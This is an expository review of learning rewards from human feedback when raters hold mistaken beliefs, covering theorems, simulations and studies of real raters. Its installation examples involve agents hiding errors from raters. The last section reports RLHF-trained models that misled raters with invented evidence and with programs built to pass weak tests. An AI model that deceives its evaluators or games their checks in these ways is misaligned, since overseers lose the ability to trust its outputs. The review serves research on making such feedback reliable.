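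For comparisons of trajectories, by contrast, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the observation return, and the logarithm of the Boltzmann choice probability is always concave in the weights. The curvature is positive if the returns are bounded and the comparisons test every combination of features. The same proof then applies to raters, with their choice probabilities in place of a policy. It also covers a learner that maximises the likelihood but can't fit the feedback exactly, whereas the bound for belief matrices covers least squares.

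The objection about a single reward also applies to raters. When some rewards cannot be distinguished from the logs, $c$ is 0 and the bound does not limit the error in the inferred reward.

### What the tests found

In small-task experiments from 2022–23, Hong and colleagues tested whether errors in the human model and errors in the inferred reward rise together. The reward in these experiments had one unknown number, so they can't show what happens when the reward is ambiguous.

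| Task | What was wrong with the assumed model | Wrong belief about dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The person underestimates how often moves go astray | Yes |
| Grid | The person discounts the future too heavily | No |
| Lunar Lander | The person misjudges how strongly the engines push sideways | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | The person is still learning to play | Not directly |
| Lunar Lander, human data | Whatever made real players differ from a near-optimal one | Probably in part |

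The grids had 8 by 4 cells and came in three layouts. Reaching the goal was worth 3, stopping at a closer waypoint was worth 1, and patches of lava trapped the agent with no reward. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed that the simulated person knew the 30% figure, but the person underestimated it and so took dangerous routes to the goal when the waypoint was safer. This could lead the learner to overestimate the goal's value.

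The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the person's belief, but KL divergence predicted the reward error better than the belief error did, and small KL divergences always came with small reward errors. In the layout where the reward error rose fastest as the belief got worse, the KL divergence also rose fastest. The same mistake about slipping has a larger effect where it changes the route.

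Lunar Lander is a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, and the researchers repeated this with 10 independent datasets. Players who misjudged the engines tended to land short of the pad, which could make the learner place it in the wrong spot. The reward error again stayed small when the KL divergence was small, both for these players and for players whose training had stopped early.

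Ten people played a version of the game with a few discrete controls. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. This looks like a false belief about the game's dynamics, although slow reactions could have the same effect. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all 10 players and treated it as the true human. The learner's model of the human mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of a sudden jump.

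This evidence is encouraging but limited. Mixing in the human policy moves the model straight towards the truth, but a developer who improves a model of real people may correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it. The imitation policy also averages over 10 players who may have had different beliefs. The researchers measured errors in the parameter, not the regret of a policy trained on it.

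### Why the results do not conflict

The negative theorems cover every possible reward at once, while the positive ones fix a reward or limit its size. In the installation example, the error in the value of an attempt is $(q-p)(x-y)$. This vanishes as the belief error $q-p$ shrinks with $x$ and $y$ fixed, but for any nonzero belief error, some $x$ and $y$ make it large enough to reverse the right decision. If the person acts as though an attempt were worth 1, a belief error of 0.1 can do this only if the values of success and failure differ by more than 10. With a belief error of 0.01, they must differ by more than 100.

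A developer who can rule out such extreme rewards regains a guarantee under the Boltzmann model. Suppose that the rewards have a limited size, and that the part of them that affects which policies are best isn't close to zero. If the person's beliefs, the learner's model of those beliefs and the real environment are also all close together, then by continuity, small enough errors in the beliefs cause only a small STARC distance. This argument isn't in the papers, and it doesn't establish how small the errors must be. That depends on the task, just as the bound for belief matrices depends on the smallest singular value.

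A penalty for large rewards gives a weaker form of this protection. In the example, a learner with such a penalty would infer $x = y = 1$ rather than rewards of −8 and 10. The learner would still be wrong if the person did care that much about the difference between success and failure.

The requirement that all three be close together is a serious limitation, because belief-aware learning is meant for people whose beliefs are far from the truth. For them, even a perfect belief model may not be enough. Suppose the person thinks that installations succeed half the time, the actual rate is 99%, and the learner knows both figures. An attempt is really worth $1 + 0.49(x-y)$, but the learner still cannot infer anything about $x - y$ from the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever a learner infers a reward from behaviour under one set of transitions and a developer uses it under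 another, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are always the maximum distance apart, however small the change in transitions. The same holds for a change of discount factor.

Hong and colleagues accept this point. They measure the error in the reward's parameters because nobody can bound the regret in a new environment without knowing that environment.

Comparisons of whole trajectories can avoid the problem. If a rater compares a successful installation with a failed one, knowing which is which, the comparison reveals $x - y$ regardless of how often the rater believes installations succeed. The learner can then combine the two rewards with the actual success rate, and update the result if the rate changes. Lang and colleagues' bound excludes ambiguity, so it assumes that the feedback determines all such differences.

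The problem returns when a log hides the outcome. If a rater trusts a silent log with probability 0.5, their feedback reveals only $0.5x + 0.5y$, the same average that the person's actions revealed. If no other feedback separates success from failure, a slightly wrong belief model can lead to an arbitrary choice between them. This happened in the earlier case with a disaster worth −10, where the inferred returns were equally wrong for every error above zero in the belief model.

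A very small singular value in the learner's own matrix is a sign of this danger. To tell whether the danger matters, a developer has to check whether the changes to the reward that barely alter the predicted feedback would alter the best policy. If they would, a comparison between a visible success and a visible failure might show which reward is right.

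## Simulation experiments with wrong or missing belief models

Simulations can help developers estimate how much damage a wrong belief model does on an ordinary task, at least for small tasks. Developers can't learn this from the worst-case theorems. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the person's reward and beliefs, then compares the reward a learner infers with the true one. Nobody can make that comparison for a real person, because the true reward is unknown.

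### What an exact belief model gains

Lang and colleagues simulated both of their installation examples. In the NumPy task, the agent can install the package quietly, install it verbosely or skip it. In the graphics-card task, the agent installs drivers and then either stops or tries to install a second package, with error messages shown or hidden. The simulated rater saw only the logs and compared them by observation return. One learner was naive, and the other had the rater's exact belief matrix. Both trained on all 28 pairs of possible runs, using exact choice probabilities instead of sampled choices, so the results contain no sampling error.

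| Task | Chance that an attempt succeeds | What the rater believes after a log that omits the second package | Naive learner's policy (regret) | Belief-aware learner's policy (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors (0.5) | Hide errors (0.5) |
| Graphics card | 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Try openly (3.5) | Stop (0) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skip (2) | Install quietly (0) |
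| NumPy | 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Install verbosely (0.5) | Install quietly (0) |

The paper reports which policies were optimal, and the regrets can be calculated from the rewards in its appendix. The belief-aware learner found the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while the naive learner never found it.

The failure in the first row comes from the ambiguity described earlier, between successes with and without hidden errors. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. All ten training runs ended with the same policy, so the luck probably came from the training procedure rather than from chance differences between runs.

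A calculation from their numbers shows how easily the second row could have gone wrong. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so a rater who suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9 values the log at

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -4.4.$$

Returns of −4.4 for both stopping and a hidden failure would fit the feedback just as well, and some assignment of rewards to states produces them. The naive learner infers these same returns. A belief-aware learner that also inferred them would have tried an installation that fails nine times out of ten.

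The belief-aware learner always had the exact matrix, so the experiment measures the gain from a correct belief model over none, but not the effect of a wrong one. For the NumPy task, the effect of some errors can be worked out with the algebra from the simplified installation example. With the returns used here, the learner keeps the right policy unless it overestimates the rater's trust in a silent log by more than 25%. That is impossible when the trust is 0.9, but when it is 0.1, a learner that assumes 0.13 already picks the verbose installation. The table shows equal success in both NumPy rows, although the result at 0.1 depends on an almost perfect belief model.

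A second experiment varied the rater's belief while the learner stayed naive. This is a kind of test of misspecification, because the learner's assumption is fixed while the rater's actual belief moves towards it or away from it. In the graphics-card task with a 50% chance of success, theory predicts that the agent hides errors until the rater's suspicion reaches 5/6, and then tries openly, which is optimal. In the NumPy task, it predicts verbose installation when trust is below 0.3 and skipping above that, so no level of trust makes the naive learner install quietly. These figures are for a penalty of 1 on hidden errors and on verbose logs. The simulations matched the predictions everywhere in the first task and in all but four cases in the second. As the rater's belief changed, the policy stayed the same over a wide range and then switched, rather than getting gradually worse.

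### The cost of assuming true beliefs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm from a wrong model more directly, although their simulated people act instead of rating. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, giving 64 candidates. The learner used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each candidate based on up to 30 steps of behaviour.

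Two of the simulated biases are false beliefs about the environment. A person with an illusion of control exaggerates how predictable the results of actions are. The model represents this by raising each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With $n = 2$, probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 94% and 6%. For an optimist, the model instead multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value to the optimist, and then rescales. With $\omega = 1$, an optimist facing two equally likely outcomes whose values differ by 2 gives the better one a probability of 88%. The other biases included short-sightedness, loss aversion and random errors.

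The measure of error was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. If all 64 candidate rewards start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a loss of $\log 64$, or about 4.2.

When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, the bias often helped. For every bias except loss aversion, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a perfectly rational person. The learner's loss was lowest with an optimist. In one grid, for example, a person stands on slippery ice beside a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person backs away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the learner can infer nothing about the rewards from that behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

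Chan and colleagues found that the learner did far worse when it wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with true beliefs. The resulting loss was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether, so it must have become confident in the wrong reward.

Rough models of a person's bias recovered much of the loss. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or that modeled short-sightedness with the wrong formula, still did better in many cases than learners that assumed the Boltzmann model. This suggests that, for a belief model, knowing which way a person's beliefs are wrong may help a lot even if the size of the error is uncertain.

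However, the setup was favourable because the true reward was always among the candidates and none of the candidates was extreme, which rules out the cases behind the worst-case theorems. Log loss also doesn't measure regret. Confusing two rewards causes no regret if they lead to the same policy, but it can if they lead to opposite policies.

Optimistic raters are also difficult for belief-aware learning because their beliefs depend on what they want. A rater who badly wants an installation to have worked may trust a log that shows no errors more than an indifferent rater would. A learner that fixes the belief matrix before inferring the return cannot account for this dependence.

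### Options the person never considered

A person may also be wrong about which options exist. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging. Similarly, a user who always installs software with verbose output because they don't know about the quiet setting might seem to like long logs.

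The Boltzmann rule shows when this kind of error matters. If the learner thinks the person chose $c$ from a set of options $C$, it assumes that

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta G(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta G(c')}}.$$

If $C$ includes an option the person never saw, the learner assumes the person passed it over. The learner then infers the correct preference if that option is worse than the person's choice, but the wrong one if it is better.

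To test this, Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across four grids containing patches of lava. Each person picked the best route from their own set, and the learner inferred the reward assuming a different set. Regret compares the learner with one that knew the person's true set, so it is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help. Each row covers 24 cases.

| Options the learner assumed | Did the person's set contain the best route? | Mean regret |
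|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Assuming too many options is therefore harmless on average if the person could see the best one. Freedman and colleagues describe it as slightly helpful, but the standard error of that mean is about 0.1, so the benefit is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the person's set with the learner's turns a case of too few options into a case of too many and reverses the sign of the regret.

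The error in the last row is the most dangerous, although a few very large regrets account for the row's average. The median regret was zero in every row, but the largest single regret in the last row was 24.7. The worst cases arise when the person chooses the best of several bad routes but the learner's set contains only better ones. The learner then infers that the person wanted the worst route available, which gives roughly the opposite of the true reward.

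Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, but another of their examples shows the limits of this advice. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and did not reach the goal. The learner wrongly assumed that the person had also considered the best route, which produced a regret of 0.666.

Unlike demonstrations and corrections, pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because the developer picks the two options and shows both to the rater.

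### Estimating beliefs from tasks with known rewards

If a developer can't safely assume what people believe, an algorithm could estimate it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the environment. Their method first estimates a person's beliefs from their behavior in tasks with known rewards, where only the beliefs are unknown. It then uses those estimates to infer the reward in new tasks.

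Known rewards aren't enough by themselves. When someone pursues a single goal, any action makes sense if they believe that it leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues deal with this in two ways. The first is to watch the person pursue several goals, because one action can't lead straight to all of them. The second is to assume that the person has confused the available actions with one another. If $T$ gives the real transition probabilities, the person's beliefs then have the form

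$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s, a')\, f(a' \mid s, a),$$

where $f(a' \mid s,a)$ is the weight the person gives to the idea that action $a$ does what $a'$ really does. Someone who thinks the left button moves right fits this form. Someone who expects an action to do something that no action can do doesn't.

The method also assumes that the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs, that these beliefs don't change, and that the learner knows the real dynamics. All these assumptions come from outside the data, as the impossibility theorem requires.

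In a simulated grid, the person's beliefs about movement differed sharply from the truth. A standard learner failed to recover the reward when it assumed those beliefs were true, but recovered it accurately when given estimates of them. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first and then rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that their own algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but usually can't find the right beliefs that way.

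They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the landing game that Hong and colleagues later used. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. The players behaved as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm inferred from their play that they expected a slower game. An assistant then used this estimate to work out where each player was trying to go next and chose the control that would take them there.

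With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. These results show that the estimated beliefs were useful, but they are weaker evidence that the beliefs were correct. Nobody measured what the players believed, and the assistant also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which may make the game easier whatever a player believes. The study didn't test whether the estimated beliefs led to a better inferred reward.

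The belief models were also small, with at most seven numbers to estimate in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need stronger assumptions, and a belief matrix for software logs would be far larger.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Known rewards may not be available. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to infer beliefs and rewards together from ratings of a robot's behaviour. In their model, a rater works out what they would do in the robot's place, given their own reward and beliefs. They then rate a run of $n$ steps by how likely they would have been to take the same actions:

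$$\text{rating} = \text{maximum} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If the rater would have taken the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the run gets 30% of the maximum.

The simulation used a grid of 49 cells, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one version, the rater thought the robot's up and down commands were swapped. In the other, the rater had all four commands mixed up. Two of the learners assumed the rater knew the real commands. One used Gong and Zhang's method with the beliefs held fixed, and the other used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. The error is the Euclidean distance between the inferred and true rewards.

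| Learner | Reward error, up and down swapped | Reward error, all commands mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates beliefs and rewards together (Gong and Zhang) | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Estimates both together (earlier method, adapted to ratings) | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Assumes true beliefs (Gong and Zhang's method) | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Assumes true beliefs (standard method) | 23.32 | 28.02 |

Estimating the beliefs cut the reward error roughly in half. When raters believed that up and down were swapped, the learners that assumed these beliefs were correct inferred the opposite of the true reward. For example, a rater who wants the robot at the top of the grid, but thinks the commands are swapped, rates the down command highly. A learner that assumes the rater understands the commands infers that the rater wants the robot at the bottom.

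A rater with true beliefs who really wanted the robot at the bottom would give similar ratings across much of the grid. To choose between the two explanations, the method relies on prior distributions over rewards and beliefs, and on a fixed rule for turning them into ratings. The reward also has a simple form that depends only on how close the robot is to the two corners. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply when the rule is known. They accept that different pairs of beliefs and rewards can still fit the same ratings, and that only their modelling assumptions decide between them. These assumptions may explain why joint estimation did well here and badly in Reddy and colleagues' experiment.

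Gong and Zhang followed this with a small online study. Participants rated seven runs of a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses in each group. Before watching, the humanoid group thought spilling more likely than the wheeled group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the humanoid was less likely to spill in the simulated task. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

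From the ratings alone, the joint method got the direction of both differences right. The version that assumed raters' beliefs were true got the difference in preferences backwards. The test used real feedback, but the evidence is weak because it checked only the direction of two differences between small groups. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

### Learning the correction from examples

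Most of this work is now at least five years old, and more recent research has relied less on explicit models of the person. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) still use tasks with known rewards but drop the behavioural model. They collect examples of behaviour paired with the rewards that produced it, and train a neural network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The network doesn't need to represent what the person believed. If people with a certain false belief always miss the target to the left, the network can learn that the target is to the right of where they end up.

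Under some technical conditions and with unlimited data, the network's prediction provably converges to the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how likely each one is. A policy trained on this average earns the highest expected return possible given the observed behaviour. The method doesn't remove ambiguity. If half the people who behave the same way assign a reward of 6 to some state and the other half assign 0, the network predicts 3.

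Experiments on a simulated robot arm tested the method with programmed behaviour instead of human demonstrations. Some demonstrators always reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. The network could correct for this error because the error was consistent, and the resulting policies were close to optimal. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrators only gestured towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward and zero or less for standard imitation methods.

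Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The benchmark contains simulated people with several biases and scores an inferred reward by how much true return a planner earns with it. Shah and colleagues had learned a model of how people plan, but Chan and colleagues describe its advantage over assuming the Boltzmann model as very limited. Schwarzer and colleagues' method came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person, using about 5,000 examples with known rewards. Having enough of these examples seems to have mattered more than a good theory of the person.

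Training the network takes a lot of data, though. The main robot experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In the harder task, when demonstrators circled around the wrong place, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The network also sometimes predicted high rewards in states that its training data didn't cover, and policies learned to exploit these predictions.

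To use this approach with raters, a developer would need comparisons from people who judge by a known return and see the same kinds of logs as in real use. The method also requires behaviour to follow the same distribution in training and in use. If raters grow more trusting as the agent improves, the learned correction goes out of date, just as an explicit belief model would.

None of these simulations involves language models, and none gives a belief-aware learner increasingly wrong belief matrices and measures the regret of the resulting policies. Chan and colleagues varied the assumed strength of a bias but measured log loss, while Hong and colleagues varied how badly a simulated person misjudged the environment but measured the error in the inferred reward. Both studied learning from people's actions, whereas RLHF learns from their judgments. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical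 Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) examines such judgments and reports that real people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about how the environment works as well as what they want.

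## Studies of real raters' beliefs

The harm from a wrong belief model depends partly on how far it is from raters' real beliefs, which may change quickly. Researchers have measured parts of this gap in real people, but mostly by comparing people's beliefs with the truth, while the error bounds require comparing those beliefs with a learner's model of them. The measurements still show which simple belief models would fail.

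### What people believe about an answer

The simplest belief model is rational expectations, under which raters' beliefs match the actual probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people for their beliefs directly, whereas Reddy and colleagues had inferred players' beliefs from their moves. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and stated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

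Given a random right answer and a random wrong one from the models, people assigned the higher probability to the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

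A learner that assumes rational expectations for such raters can infer the wrong reward. Suppose long and short answers are each correct half the time, but raters think long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 60%. Raters will then prefer the long answers. A learner that assumes raters put both at 50% can't explain this preference by correctness, so it may conclude that raters value length itself.

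People's mistakes seem regular enough to model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people judging where a language model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong elsewhere. Standard language-processing methods could predict these judgements, though the judgements were often inaccurate. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with.

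### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues turn their cliff-road example, in which the preferred route depends on how well the rater thinks the car drives, into a preference model. The rater imagines a policy that the agent will follow after training. Let $A^{\text{bel}}(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, which is how much better it is to take $a$ now and then follow the imagined policy than to follow that policy from the start. The rater compares the total advantage of the two trajectories:

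$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\text{bel}}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\text{bel}}(s'_t,a'_t)\Big]\Big).$$

A rater's belief about how the agent will act can lead to a bad policy. For example, a safe first move might earn 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between winning and losing the same amount. A rater who expects the agent to choose well prefers the risky move. If the trained agent then loses more than half the time, the safe move would have been better on average.

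Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater's belief with an ideal belief, one that would produce the best policy obtainable from the given comparisons. If the agent could learn any policy and had unlimited error-free comparisons, the rater should assume that the agent will behave perfectly. If the agent is limited, the rater should assume that it will behave as well as it can.

Their theorem bounds the cost of a mistaken belief. Suppose the rater compares single steps without random errors, training obeys every preference, and the rater's belief about the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. If $\pi^*$ is the policy trained under the ideal belief and $\pi^\delta$ the policy trained under the mistaken one, then

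$$J(\pi^\delta) \ge J(\pi^*) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The mistake changes the policy only if it makes the wrong action look best, and that action can be worse by at most $\delta$. The agent might return to the same state at every step, and with discounting those visits add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistake of 0.1 lowers the return by at most 1. Multiplying this bound by the discounted share of time that the agent spends in that state makes it tighter, so mistakes about rarely visited states lower the return only a little.

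The proof has a gap because it assumes the ideal belief gives each action its actual value under the trained policy, while the definition also allows beliefs that only rank the actions correctly. If such a belief gave two actions almost equal values, a tiny error could lead to choosing a much worse action.

$\delta$ measures how far the rater's belief is from an ideal belief, not how wrong the learner is about the rater's belief. This also matters for belief-aware learning, because a learner that knows a rater trusts a clumsy car can allow for that trust, even though the rater's $\delta$ is large. If the rater has the ideal belief, $\delta$ is 0, but a learner that assumes some other belief will still misinterpret the rater's feedback.

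Dandekar and colleagues also varied the mistake in simulations. An agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs, and some percentage of its moves were random. A simulated rater assumed a value for this percentage, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training on the rater's preferences.

| Random moves the rater assumed | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
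|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but the harm from a mistaken belief varied widely. Assuming 10% random moves when there were none lost more than half the return, while assuming none when 30% were random lost only 0.37. A smaller mistake sometimes did more harm than a larger one. When half the agent's moves were random, a rater who assumed 10% did more harm than one who assumed none.

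### How priming and instructions change feedback

To find out whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. The clips in each pair showed the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

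People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have given more cautious answers about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

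The analysis left out a lot of data. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. The videos may also have affected confidence, so this filter could have distorted the comparison. Nobody asked participants for a probability that the car would crash, so the evidence that their beliefs changed comes from written comments about the car's skills, which GPT-4 scored lower in the crash group. The crash may also have reminded people of the dangers of driving and made them care more about safety, which would be a change in values.

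Under either explanation, one short video was enough to change the feedback. A developer who fits a belief model to raters who have seen a polished demonstration can't assume it will work for raters who have seen a failure. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the agent's current behaviour at regular intervals. This should make raters' beliefs more accurate, but each showing would also change those beliefs, so the belief model would need refitting each time.

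The question raters answer can also matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a small delivery game, then asked them to compare routes. Some people judge a route by its score and others by the quality of the decisions in it. For example, winning a lottery scores higher than losing it, even if buying the ticket was unwise.

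Showing people each route's score made their preferences fit the score-based model better, and showing them how far each route fell short of the best decisions made their preferences fit the decision-based model better. Each group had about 40 people. Changing only the question, in groups of nine or ten people, had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards judging by score. In a version with random shortcuts, a question meant to draw attention to where each route ended up moved people significantly towards judging decisions instead.

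These experiments changed how people turned their values into choices, not what they thought had happened. A belief-aware learner could easily confuse the two. If rewording the question makes its choice rule wrong, it may fit the new answers by changing its estimate of the reward or the beliefs. Making raters follow the assumed rule doesn't guarantee a good learned reward either. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by score, those people's preferences fitted the score-based model much better, but the learned reward performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute the poor performance to ambiguity in the score-based model.

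### Differences between raters

A single belief model also assumes that raters believe roughly the same things, but even experts can disagree consistently about the same output. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One expert's average was more than half a point above another's. The more generous expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well they handled boundaries, and the stricter expert gave 163 of those a 2.

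Such gaps can arise even when raters hold the same beliefs about what the AI did. *NewsBench* (2026) reports that when experts disagreed about whether claims in AI-written news were factual, they mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, they might differ over whether evidence about some countries supports a claim about "most states". In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged points that AI systems had made in reviews of research papers. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a point was correct but only 59% of the time on how significant it was. Significance was rated on three levels and correctness on two, which makes agreement on significance less likely, but it was still lower after a correction for chance.

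Some disagreement between raters may not reflect stable opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful, and it moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A learner that attributes every difference between raters to their beliefs will therefore infer, and correct for, beliefs the raters don't hold.

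When raters' beliefs differ, a learner that knows only the average belief can still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose half the raters in the installation example trust a silent log with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, so they value it at 5.4 and 0.6 respectively, against 5 for the verbose log. With $\beta = 1$, the trusting raters choose the silent log 60% of the time and the suspicious ones 1% of the time, or about 31% overall. A learner that treats them as one person infers a value of 4.2 for the silent log, although the average value is 3. Even if it knows that the average trust is 0.5 and that skipping is worth 0, it infers a return of 8.4 for silent success instead of 6, so it would choose a silent installation over an alternative worth 7.

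### When training changes what raters see

A belief model may fit raters well before training and still fail afterwards, because training changes the outputs they judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could evaluate a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and they could use the model's answer and argument to help them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

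| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors judging the models' outputs after RLHF than before.

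The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and later work casts doubt on how they were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. The language model was given so little of it that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages in the version with the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the other two rows of the table. The programming problems had similar but milder cuts, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the programming result.

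Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. This defence is somewhat convincing where raters see only part of an agent's work. It doesn't justify hiding the passage from the language model, since an agent usually knows more about its own work than the rater does.

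The dispute is about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs. Even so, the human measurements show that raters' accuracy can fall sharply when the policy changes, whatever caused the change. Raters may trust a fluent argument with quotations as much as they did before, even though such arguments are now wrong more often. A belief model that takes its probabilities from records of the old policy, as under rational expectations, would then be out of date. A model of what raters themselves believe might stay accurate for longer, but it would have to cover kinds of output that nobody had seen when the developer fitted it.

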